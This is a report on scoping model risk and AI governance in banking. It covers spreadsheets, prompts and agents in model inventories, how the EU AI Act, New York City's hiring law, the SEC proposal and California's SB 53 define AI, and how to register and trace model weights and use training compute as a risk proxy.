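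The bank had treated the calculation as a model and reviewed it before use. The reviewers missed the formula error. They noticed the manual copying, but the bank approved the model anyway. The modeller reported to a trader, who told him in an email on January 23, 2012 to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. Thorne and Collins also list inadequate resources among the conditions the bank's inquiry recorded. The bank found the formula error only after returning to the old model in May.

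A wider definition of "model" would not have helped much in the London Whale case, because the model involved already had the bank's attention. The case is still sometimes used to argue that banks should register more spreadsheets as models. A better record might have helped if it had listed every spreadsheet in the chain and required someone to recalculate a few results independently. A check with numbers as simple as 100 and 110 would have made the error obvious. The case also shows a weakness in RiskSpan's advice to set aside spreadsheets without links, because a scan for links misses data that people copy and paste.

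### Britain's middle category

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) divides quantitative methods into three groups. Models get the full framework of inventory, validation and monitoring. A deterministic method, such as a fixed set of rules, always gives the same output for the same input. If such a method isn't a model but is complex and has a material bearing on business decisions, the firm "should consider" applying the relevant parts of that framework. The PRA generally expects "sound and clearly documented management controls" for all other deterministic methods.

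The PRA explains the middle group by noting that changes in technology allow rules and algorithms to be far more complex and more statistical than before. A bank may therefore have good reason to question whether they suit an important decision, even if they produce no estimate.

Several banks objected during the consultation that a broad reading could cover methods they did not normally treat as models. They asked which methods the PRA had in mind and which parts of the framework should apply to them. The PRA gave two examples, financial crime detection systems and electronic trading systems built from many interdependent components, but did not say which parts of the framework should apply. Forvis Mazars suggests that a firm might include such methods in its model inventory.

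Mitratech overstates how strict the British rule is. Its article says a binding requirement explicitly covers spreadsheets and other end-user computing tools. Under the rule, firms need only consider applying parts of the framework to complex, material methods, and a simple spreadsheet that is not a model needs only documented controls. Mitratech has better support for its warning that a bank working in both countries cannot apply the American exclusion of simple spreadsheet arithmetic to its British business.

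Under the British approach, the dispute agent's $500 refund check is material but simple, so the bank could document the limit, say who may change it and test that the payment system enforces it. If the bank replaced the check with 600 rules combining the merchant, the country and the customer's history, the result would still be deterministic but complex enough for the middle group. An independent reviewer might then check whether the rules conflict and whether they refuse too many valid claims. The American guidance would normally exclude both versions.

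### Widen the definition, keep two lists or keep one

The most direct way to bring borderline tools under control is to classify more of them as models. This helps a bank find them, as Condie's example suggests, but doesn't give it more people to review them. Condie reports that most modelling teams had not substantially increased their staff, and that their systems, many of them manual, were designed for far fewer items. A team with enough time to review 300 models for 25 working days each would have two and a half days for each of 3,000 items. Mitratech, which argues for strong controls on spreadsheets, accepts that the broad American definition of 2011 led to inventories so large that banks struggled to set priorities.

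A second option is to keep a separate register for tools, with lighter requirements that omit the statistical tests a forecast needs. RiskSpan recommends checking the documentation, tracing inputs to an authoritative source, reading every formula and building an independent copy to see whether it gives the same answers. It leaves out back-testing, which compares past forecasts with what happened, because a calculator makes no forecasts.

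Chambers and Hamill describe how hard such a register was to run. Their project began after external auditors commented on the bank's dependence on complex spreadsheets. The operational risk department owned the policy, IT owned the control standards and internal audit enforced them. Managers had to list their critical tools on a template and record who owned each one, how many people used it and how often it changed.

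Many managers needed reminders, and some declared too many tools or too few. The project team found several highly critical tools that nobody had listed because nobody felt they owned them. Staff used other tools so routinely that they no longer recognised them as tools.

The bank could not always control the tools it found. One spreadsheet compared trades in two of the bank's systems, using a 400-line macro (a recorded sequence of commands) followed by heavy manual editing. The team could have tested it only by producing the whole report a second time, so they had to rebuild the spreadsheet. Managers lacked the skills to apply the standards themselves, and the queue for IT development was long. The project made some progress with the finance department, where offering to save staff time won more cooperation than talking about risk alone. But new senior executives withdrew support for central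 control, and the bank suspended the project.

*A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (2010) describes a later, more successful case, in which a company let spreadsheet owners register and update their own files online. Together with training and monitoring, this improved the inventory considerably, though the paper gives no numbers. Its explanation is plausible because the people who use spreadsheets are the first to know when one changes, and new ones appear every day.

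Keeping separate registers for models and tools can split up connected items. A validator who looks up a fraud score in the model inventory may not learn that it depends on a merchant list in the tool register. When a tool becomes a model, someone has to move its record, and its history may be lost.

Condie proposes a single register in which each item has a status. Staff can promote a tool to a model or demote it as its importance changes, and the level of scrutiny changes with the status. Mitratech adds tags for each country, so one record can show that a spreadsheet is outside the American model definition but inside the British rules. Both companies sell software for this kind of register, and Condie calls it feasible but doesn't report how well it worked at any particular bank.

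One register is the best of the three options, mainly because it keeps the links between items. But it can fail in the same way as a wider definition if every entry requires as much information as a model's entry. A short record for items with the lowest status would avoid this, much as Canada's regulator asks for only a few facts about models with negligible risk. Items should be promoted based on facts that staff can check, such as a new link to a model or an increase in the amount of money involved. Demotion needs approval from someone other than the owner, because a lower status means less work for the owner.

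### Prompts, skill files and agents that staff build themselves

Business staff now write instructions for AI agents as they once wrote spreadsheet formulas. A skill file contains instructions that an agent loads when a task requires them, such as how to word a letter refusing a refund. An employee builds a no-code agent by filling in forms and describing the job in ordinary language.

People build these tools for familiar reasons. Chambers and Hamill found that spreadsheets filled the gap between what IT systems could do and what the business needed. Of the more than 70 regular Excel users who came to the project's training, only five had ever taken an Excel course. Employees who write prompts are unlikely to have had more training in testing them. Mitratech reports that business users already run AI-generated code and calculators built with language models outside IT's control.

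Copied prompts cause similar trouble. Suppose the bank's office in another country copies the dispute agent's prompt, translates it and changes the refund limit. A month later, lawyers correct the rule on cancelled hotel bookings in the original prompt, but the copy keeps the old rule until someone remembers that it exists. A register should therefore record where a copied prompt came from, so that the owner of the original can warn the others. It should also name a current employee as each prompt's owner, because otherwise prompts will go unclaimed, as the critical spreadsheets did.

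Hidden data may be a bigger problem with agents than with spreadsheets. An employee might give an agent a reference spreadsheet with 50 visible rows and 5,000 hidden ones. If the software that converts the file to text for the model copies every row, the agent could quote a customer hidden data that nobody meant to share.

The comparison is weaker for actions. A spreadsheet usually affects the world only after somebody reads it or sends it on, which gives that person a chance, though sometimes a small one, to notice a mistake. In 2026, an error in uploading a spreadsheet led the City of Austin to overpay 675 employees, according to Thorne and Collins. In 2003, a cut-and-paste mistake at the energy company TransAlta produced binding bids that cost it $24 million. People still chose to submit those files, whereas the dispute agent chooses each refund as it runs and can pay hundreds before anyone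 looks at one.

Reviewing a prompt also differs from reviewing a spreadsheet. A reviewer can read a formula and work out what it will do, then rebuild the spreadsheet and expect identical answers. An agent's answers vary between runs, so a reviewer has to test it on many complaints and count the mistakes. RiskSpan tells reviewers they don't need to check Excel's own arithmetic. They can't skip the equivalent check for an agent, because the vendor's model may misread an instruction that is clear to the reviewer, and a new version of the model may misread a different one.

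Most of the old sorting tests also work badly on prompts. A prompt may contain no calculations, links or estimates, so a bank that filtered prompts like spreadsheets would exclude the instructions that govern thousands of refunds. The materiality test works better. Running a core business function and sending output outside the bank were already enough to put a tool on Chambers and Hamill's list, and the dispute agent does both. But their criteria don't cover what the tool is allowed to do on its own.

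For agents, a change in permissions is the clearest reason for promotion. If an employee builds a no-code agent that reads complaints and suggests whether to pay a refund, and a colleague makes every decision, a short entry naming the owner, the purpose and the data it can read would probably be enough. If an administrator then lets the agent pay refunds of up to $500, it should move to the higher status and go through testing before the new permission takes effect, even if its prompt hasn't changed. The bank can demote it again once an administrator confirms that the payment system no longer accepts its requests, but deleting the sentence about refunds from the prompt would not be enough.

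## How laws define AI models, AI systems and automated decision tools

Lawmakers face much the same problem as a bank writing its own definition of an agent, because a company that falls outside a legal definition escapes the duties that come with it. The definition in the European Union's AI Act depends mainly on the technique the software uses, the one in New York City's hiring law on the software's role in a decision, and the one in California's SB 53 on the company that trains the model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a definition so broad that technique hardly mattered, and later withdrew it.

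### The European Union's "AI system"

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its definition of an AI system has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements:

- the system is machine-based
- its design gives it some level of autonomy
- it may adapt after deployment
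- it has explicit or implicit objectives
- it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs"
- the outputs are predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or the like
- they can influence a physical or virtual environment

Most of these elements exclude few systems. Because of the word "may", a system can qualify without adapting, and the Commission counts any reasonable degree of independence from people as autonomy. An ordinary payroll program has an objective, an output and an effect on the world, but it doesn't infer anything. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on whether it infers.

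In the Commission's view, whether a system infers depends mainly on how developers built it. A spam filter that learned from emails labelled "spam" and "not spam" qualifies, but a database search for last month's customers doesn't, because a person wrote all the instructions it follows. Under Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, inference also includes methods in which software reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded.

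In most cases, a system's technique therefore determines whether it counts as AI, although the legislators tried to avoid this. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), the first draft of the Act listed AI methods in an annex, including general statistics and optimisation. Critics objected that the list would cover much conventional software. A compromise draft replaced the annex with recitals that named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as machine learning. The final definition names no method, so the Commission had to address individual methods in its guidelines.

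The Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition of an AI system to face no requirements under it. The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, and have not started yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that an amendment adopted in May moved their start to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

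### Whether a credit scorecard is AI

Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a loan applicant to get a total z, then turns z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Banks often convert the weights into points on a scorecard. In Poretschkin's example, a monthly income between 3,000 and 5,000 is worth −3 points and a record with no payments 30 to 59 days late is worth 8, for a total of 5. A record with one such late payment is worth −13 instead of 8, which lowers the total to −16.

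A scorecard like this can decide whether someone gets a loan, but the guidelines leave it unclear whether the scorecard is AI. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It accepts that such models can infer, but finds that they don't go beyond "basic data processing" and treats many years of established use as a sign of this. Recital 12 supports the opposite view, because it says that the capacity to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing.

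Banks want the narrow reading. In *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), a position paper on behalf of about 2,500 financial firms and insurers, the German Banking Industry Committee interprets the guidelines as excluding stand-alone regression altogether. The committee argues that people fix such a model's structure in advance, that anyone can trace its results, and that banks already validate it under other rules. It also worries that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, may be changing its position.

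The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues for a broader definition of AI in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It reads the exclusion as covering regression only when engineers use it to speed up another calculation, so a regression that decides who receives public benefits would still count as AI. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, takes a similar position and points to the effects of such systems on credit, insurance prices and welfare.

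ICCL's reading fits the wording better. A scorecard doesn't speed up an optimisation method, and Poretschkin also finds that regression models are generally unrelated to improving or accelerating one. The banks' complaint about duplicate rules is a reasonable argument for lighter duties, but it doesn't show that a scorecard makes no inferences. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines.

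Poretschkin grades systems by how much the data shape the way a system turns inputs into outputs. The table illustrates these levels with credit-scoring examples.

| Level | What the data determine | Example in credit scoring | Is it an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Credit officers choose every point value | Generally not |
| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula | Regression sets the points for income bands that staff drew | Disputed |
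| 2 | A choice among options that people listed | Software also picks which facts to use | Unclear |
| 3 | The structure of the rules | A decision tree draws its own bands | Very probably |
| 4 | How the system represents its input | A neural network finds its own patterns in account histories | Very probably |

Language models are at level 4, so nobody seriously disputes that they infer. For scorecards, Poretschkin concludes that the whole data workflow matters, because software may have constructed the inputs to a simple regression in an earlier step. The German committee also wants authorities to judge the system as a whole, based on whether "decision-shaping logic" comes from adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable mechanisms.

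A bank could avoid a definition like this by redesigning its system. If an analyst draws the income bands that software used to draw, the system may drop from level 3 to level 1. Applicants could get almost the same scores as before, and the bank would have a better argument that the Act doesn't apply. A bank has some reason to try this, because the fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

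Systems that apply fixed rules may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of public registers in Germany, cites a warning by Soizic Pénicaud and the organisation IA Ciudadana that rule-based systems for deciding eligibility could be left out of both the EU's database and any national register that borrows the definition. The boundary is unclear here too, since the German committee lists expert systems in health insurance as outside the definition, while the Commission names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as examples of AI.

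People who have to apply the definition find it hard. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) tested ways of guiding practitioners through the Act, and users often couldn't tell whether their system was an AI system. The study's data predate the Commission's guidelines, but these may not have helped much, since the Commission writes in them that no automatic determination is possible. Another legal blog, Technology's Legal Edge, objects to the "regulatory cliff" between AI and everything else in *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), and proposes increasing scrutiny gradually with a system's adaptability and autonomy.

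The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act, and it does not appear to have ruled on whether a credit scorecard is an AI system.

### How an agent falls under two sets of EU rules

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which show significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. The large language models behind most agents fit this description. The Act doesn't define the broader term "AI model", but under recital 97 a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

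Other laws and standards are no clearer about the boundary between models and systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and counted 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of a model. They traced most official definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, whose 2024 paper used "AI model" in five senses. The OECD deliberately did not address liability, but the EU then used its vocabulary in a law that assigns duties.

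Sun and colleagues propose a test that an engineer could apply to neural networks. The model is the trained parameters, or weights, and the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use them. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. By this test, the dispute agent's weights are part of the model, and its system prompt, scaffold and refund limit are among the system's other components.

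The difference between a model and an application built on it can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because parts they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the handling of personal data in training, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the service, but any personal data the model had absorbed may have stayed in its weights.

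The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will also be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems then both apply. For the dispute agent, the vendor would be responsible for the language model, and a bank that built the agent for its own use would be responsible for the system. Since August 2, 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied to agents that deal directly with people. Settling card disputes isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but if the bank let the same agent decide who gets a credit card, the agent could become high-risk even if its weights didn't change.

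The Commission calls its views preliminary and writes "typically" because the law doesn't define an agent. MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that these views prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules just by banning credit decisions in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. A product that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as high-risk.

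The draft also covers systems split into parts that look harmless on their own. For example, a lending agent might use one tool to copy income figures from payslips and another to score the applicant. The payslip reader might be exempt on its own because it does a narrow procedural task. Under the draft, it loses the exemption once it is part of a complex system that influences key aspects of the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft extends this approach to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

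In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the software industry association BSA objects that the maker of the payslip reader could acquire high-risk duties because of how another company used its product. BSA would assign responsibility to the company that puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use. It also argues that "material influence", one of the draft's tests, has no reliable boundary and could cover an entire business process.

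BSA's point about suppliers is fair, because the maker of a component often can't see where it ends up, but it is a weak argument within one organisation. A bank that assembles the lending agent knows what every part is for, so it can fairly treat the parts as one system. The European Commission's consultation was due to close on July 23, 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and BSA was still asking for changes to the draft in September.

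### New York City's test of a tool's role

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment by the research institute Data & Society, describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

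The definition covers any computational process that comes from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. It applies only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace" its own discretion in hiring or promotion. The law excludes tools that neither support these decisions nor materially affect people, and its examples include calculators and spreadsheets.

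The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the test further in its rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

A bank might score job applicants with software, an interview and a written test. If the software's score has 40% of the weight and the other two have 30% each, the law applies. If the software's score has 33%, the interview 34% and the test 33%, the law doesn't apply, as long as the software's score never overrules the rest. The bank can switch between these cases with the same software and applicants by moving seven percentage points of weight in a document that no applicant will see.

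Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained to The New York Times in 2023 that the narrowing had watered down the law. In most companies a hiring manager makes the final choice, so the employer can argue that the software only helped.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined what employers did with this freedom. They had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires and record what a job applicant would experience. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

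The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided that their software didn't "substantially assist" anyone. The law didn't require an employer to publish that decision, so an outsider couldn't tell whether an employer that published nothing had broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, which is a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have concluded that their tools were out of scope, or may not have published their audits, so the published audits can't show how hiring software performs in general.

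The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, and published the results in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's press release, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit.

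Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. More checking will help with employers that plainly ignore the law, but less with the bank that set the score's weight at 33%, because an inspector would need to know how its recruiters use the score in practice. No court appears to have decided how much assistance is "substantial".

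### The SEC's "covered technology"

The SEC proposed rules in the summer of 2023 for brokers and investment advisers that use technology to influence investors. It worried that an app could steer customers towards trades that earned the firm more money. The proposal would have required firms to eliminate such conflicts of interest or neutralise their effect.

The SEC's proposed rules would have applied to any "covered technology". *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* quotes the start of the definition, which lists an "analytical, technological, or computational function", algorithms, models and a "correlation matrix, or similar method or process". The technology would also have had to optimise for, predict, guide, forecast or direct investment-related behaviour or outcomes.

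The SEC wanted wording that would still work when the technology changed. It was open about how broad this made the definition of covered technology, which would have included a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to recommend a mix of investments. The definition would not have included a web page that only showed customers their balance and past returns, so a firm had few ways to avoid it except by giving investors plain information.

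Industry objected to the definition's breadth. The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents firms that sell retirement products, argued that it would "paralyze and cast a shadow on the present" instead of setting guardrails for the future, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Free Writings (2025), a legal blog, calls the proposal extremely controversial.

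The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) records the proposal's formal withdrawal in June 2025 and states that any future action would start with a new proposal. Because the definition never took effect, no court or examiner had to apply it. Its breadth was probably not the only reason for the withdrawal, as the SEC dropped thirteen other proposals from the previous administration at the same time.

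The proposal combined a broad definition with a demanding duty, so a firm would have had to look for conflicts of interest in its simplest spreadsheets as well as in its trading app. A broad definition is less burdensome when, as in Canada, models with negligible risk need only a short record.

### California's rules for developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of computing power. The law adds duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

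Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, so the law also covers models that haven't been released to customers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

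An earlier bill, SB 1047, used the computing power and cost of training to decide which models it covered. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53 still has a model threshold, but it adds a test of the company's size and requires less.

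Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for making the company the main target of regulation. They suggest triggers such as a developer's total spending on AI research and development, which would spare small firms the paperwork. They think much of the risk comes from how a developer behaves across all its work, including its security and what it does with unreleased models. A rule that describes one model may also go out of date when training methods change, while a company's spending remains a fair sign of whether it is working at the frontier.

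A test based on company revenue can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a developer with revenue of $480 million has no duty to publish a safety framework, however capable its model is. The law counts affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a big company to get under the limit by moving its research into a subsidiary. No court appears to have ruled on these definitions. California's Department of Technology must review them every year from 2027 and recommend updates.

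SB 53 changes very little directly for the bank with the dispute agent. The bank doesn't train frontier models, so it isn't a frontier developer, whatever powers it gives the agent. Its vendor may be one, and if so, the bank can read the vendor's framework and model reports. Those documents can't cover the refund limit, because the bank sets that itself.

### Writing a scope definition for agents

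An organisation that writes its own definition can look inside its own systems, which a legislature cannot do, so it should base the definition on facts that its staff can check. Sun and colleagues recommend the same for laws: each part of a definition should correspond to something observable or documented, so that a non-specialist can apply it. The terms "infers", when applied to scorecards, and "substantially assist", when applied to hiring software, don't meet this standard. It is much easier to establish whether a program calls a language model, by checking its code or the vendor's bill.

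A bank could start with wording like this:

> An agent is software in which a language model's output determines what the software does next, and that can access a bank system or send messages outside the team that runs it. Parts that work together for one purpose count as one agent. An agent is still in scope if a person approves some or all of its actions.

The definition covers the dispute agent and a program that reads incoming emails and forwards each one to the department a language model picks. A credit scorecard isn't an agent and stays in the model inventory. The $500 refund check isn't an agent either, but the bank would describe it in the dispute agent's entry, because the two work together. A simple chatbot falls outside the definition until somebody lets it look things up in the customer database.

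This wording still depends partly on technique, so it leaves out a payment program with fixed rules, even if that program can move more money than the dispute agent. Removing the words "language model" would fix this but create the SEC's problem, because almost every automated program in the bank would become an agent. It is better to register the program as a tool, like a spreadsheet, and record its payment limit there.

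Without the sentence about approval, an owner could use New York's loophole and argue that the dispute agent only assists, because a colleague clicks "approve" on each refund. That colleague may read every case carefully in January but approve two hundred an hour by June, and no document would show the change. Human approval is a good reason for lighter duties while it works, but the agent should still have an entry.

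The definition should determine only whether something is registered, and how much testing it needs should depend on its materiality. Staff then have less reason to redesign a system or reword its description just to keep it off the register.

If a team concludes that its software isn't an agent, it should also record the reason and the date, and someone outside the team should agree. An internal auditor can then check a sample of these exclusions, which New York's investigators had no way to do. The reason should be a fact about the system, such as its lack of access to bank systems. A line in the user guide telling people not to use the software for refunds isn't enough, just as a disclaimer in the terms of service carries little weight under the Commission's draft.

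The bank should name one person or committee to decide cases that remain doubtful, publish the decisions internally as worked examples, and review the wording every year, as California plans to do. The German banks complained that they had invested based on one reading of the AI Act and then heard that it might change. Business teams will have the same complaint if the bank's answer depends on whom they ask, so a decision should stand until the person or committee replaces it in writing and gives affected teams time to adjust.

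## Registering the model weights

The simplest thing to register is the set of weights behind each agent. A bank with forty agents may use only five sets of weights, and their developers have probably tested all five. Much AI regulation also applies to the trained model, so a bank that registers weights can use work that developers and public bodies have already done.

### What an entry contains

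An entry should identify the weights, state their origin and record where they run. If the bank holds the weights on its own servers, the best identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so two people who get the same hash almost certainly have the same file. If a vendor runs the model, the bank can identify it only by a version name. Some vendors offer both a dated name, which should always refer to the same version, and a general name, which refers to the newest one. The entry should use the dated name if there is one.

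A hash can't show that two files are related. Developers often fine-tune existing weights, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. They also compress models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values (sixteen in a 4-bit copy). Each step produces a new hash, so the entry also needs a field for the parent model. One model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes an IBM model on Hugging Face with 146.

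What the bank can find out depends on who runs the model.

| Where the model runs | What the bank can see | What could change without the bank knowing |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own servers | The whole file and its hash | Nothing, if staff check the hash |
| A hosting company that serves open weights | The advertised name and the answers | The host could switch to a compressed copy or another model |
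| The developer's own service | The version name and the answers | Weights, compression, hidden instructions |
| Inside another company's product | Often only the product's name | All of these, and the choice of model |

Whoever runs the model usually also receives the text of each customer's complaint, which is another reason to record the host.

### Tracing where weights came from

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). The paper cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no stated parent. Its software tests whether one model descends from another by taking the numbers at the same positions in both weight files and calculating the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. Fine-tuning and compression change most weights only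 slightly, so a descendant's weights stay close to its parent's. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

In a test on 15 public models, the software named the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it matched no model to an unrelated one. However, a similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, and Huawei denied copying. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure, so 0.927 is high, but less striking than it seems without that comparison.

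These methods can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also found that a weight-based test separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from distilled models. A distilled model may still have picked up the other model's faults, so a bank that searches its register for descendants of a flawed model could miss it.

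Product names can hide a model's origin too. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that after users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model through a third company, Fireworks AI. A bank that had entered "Composer 2, Cursor" in its register would have missed both Moonshot and Fireworks.

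### Why weights are an attractive unit

There are few important sets of weights, at least if versions derived from them aren't counted separately. In 2025, The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met the EU's computing criterion for general-purpose models, and another 126 that might. A regulator could keep a list of that length, and large developers are easy to find. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registers of this kind. It argues that the registration schemes then emerging in the US, the EU and China gave governments too little insight into models' capabilities, architecture, computing power and security.

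Some dangerous abilities depend heavily on the weights, so it makes sense to test for them once per model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With the same allowance of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. A bank does not have the staff to repeat such tests for each of its agents, and has no reason to do so.

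A register of weights also gives a bank the component records it needs to find every agent affected by a flaw in one model. The bank should check agents that use fine-tuned versions of that model as well, though these may not share the flaw.

### Training compute as a proxy for risk

Regulators can't test every model in depth, so some use the amount of computation in training to decide which ones deserve attention. They count floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is

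C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 300 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. With 100 billion weights, it takes 6 × 10²⁴.

| Operations in training | What happens above this level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | The EU generally treats a model that can produce text, speech, images or video as general-purpose | In use |
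| 10²⁴ | Training would be banned under a proposed international agreement | Proposal |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes systemic risk and adds duties | In force |
| 10²⁶ | Developers had to report to the US government | Revoked |

By the estimate above, only the larger model would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The proposed ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely.

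Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because very large runs are expensive and hard to hide. But it is a rough guide to ability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training.

The EU also uses compute to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, if the company can't find out the original's training compute and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Cursor said that only a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the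 original model, Kimi. If so, Cursor's own training would have used three times as much compute as the original and nine times the EU's threshold.

The limit doesn't apply to the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that further training by that provider never creates a new model. The dispute agent's vendor could therefore retrain its model heavily without the EU regarding it as a new one, so the bank needs a stricter rule for deciding when to test again.

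### More computation at run time

A model can also use computation after training, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts at a task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK and finds that none covers this run-time computation. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make such thresholds unworkable, because a model trained below a threshold might become as capable as one above it if somebody spends enough on running it.

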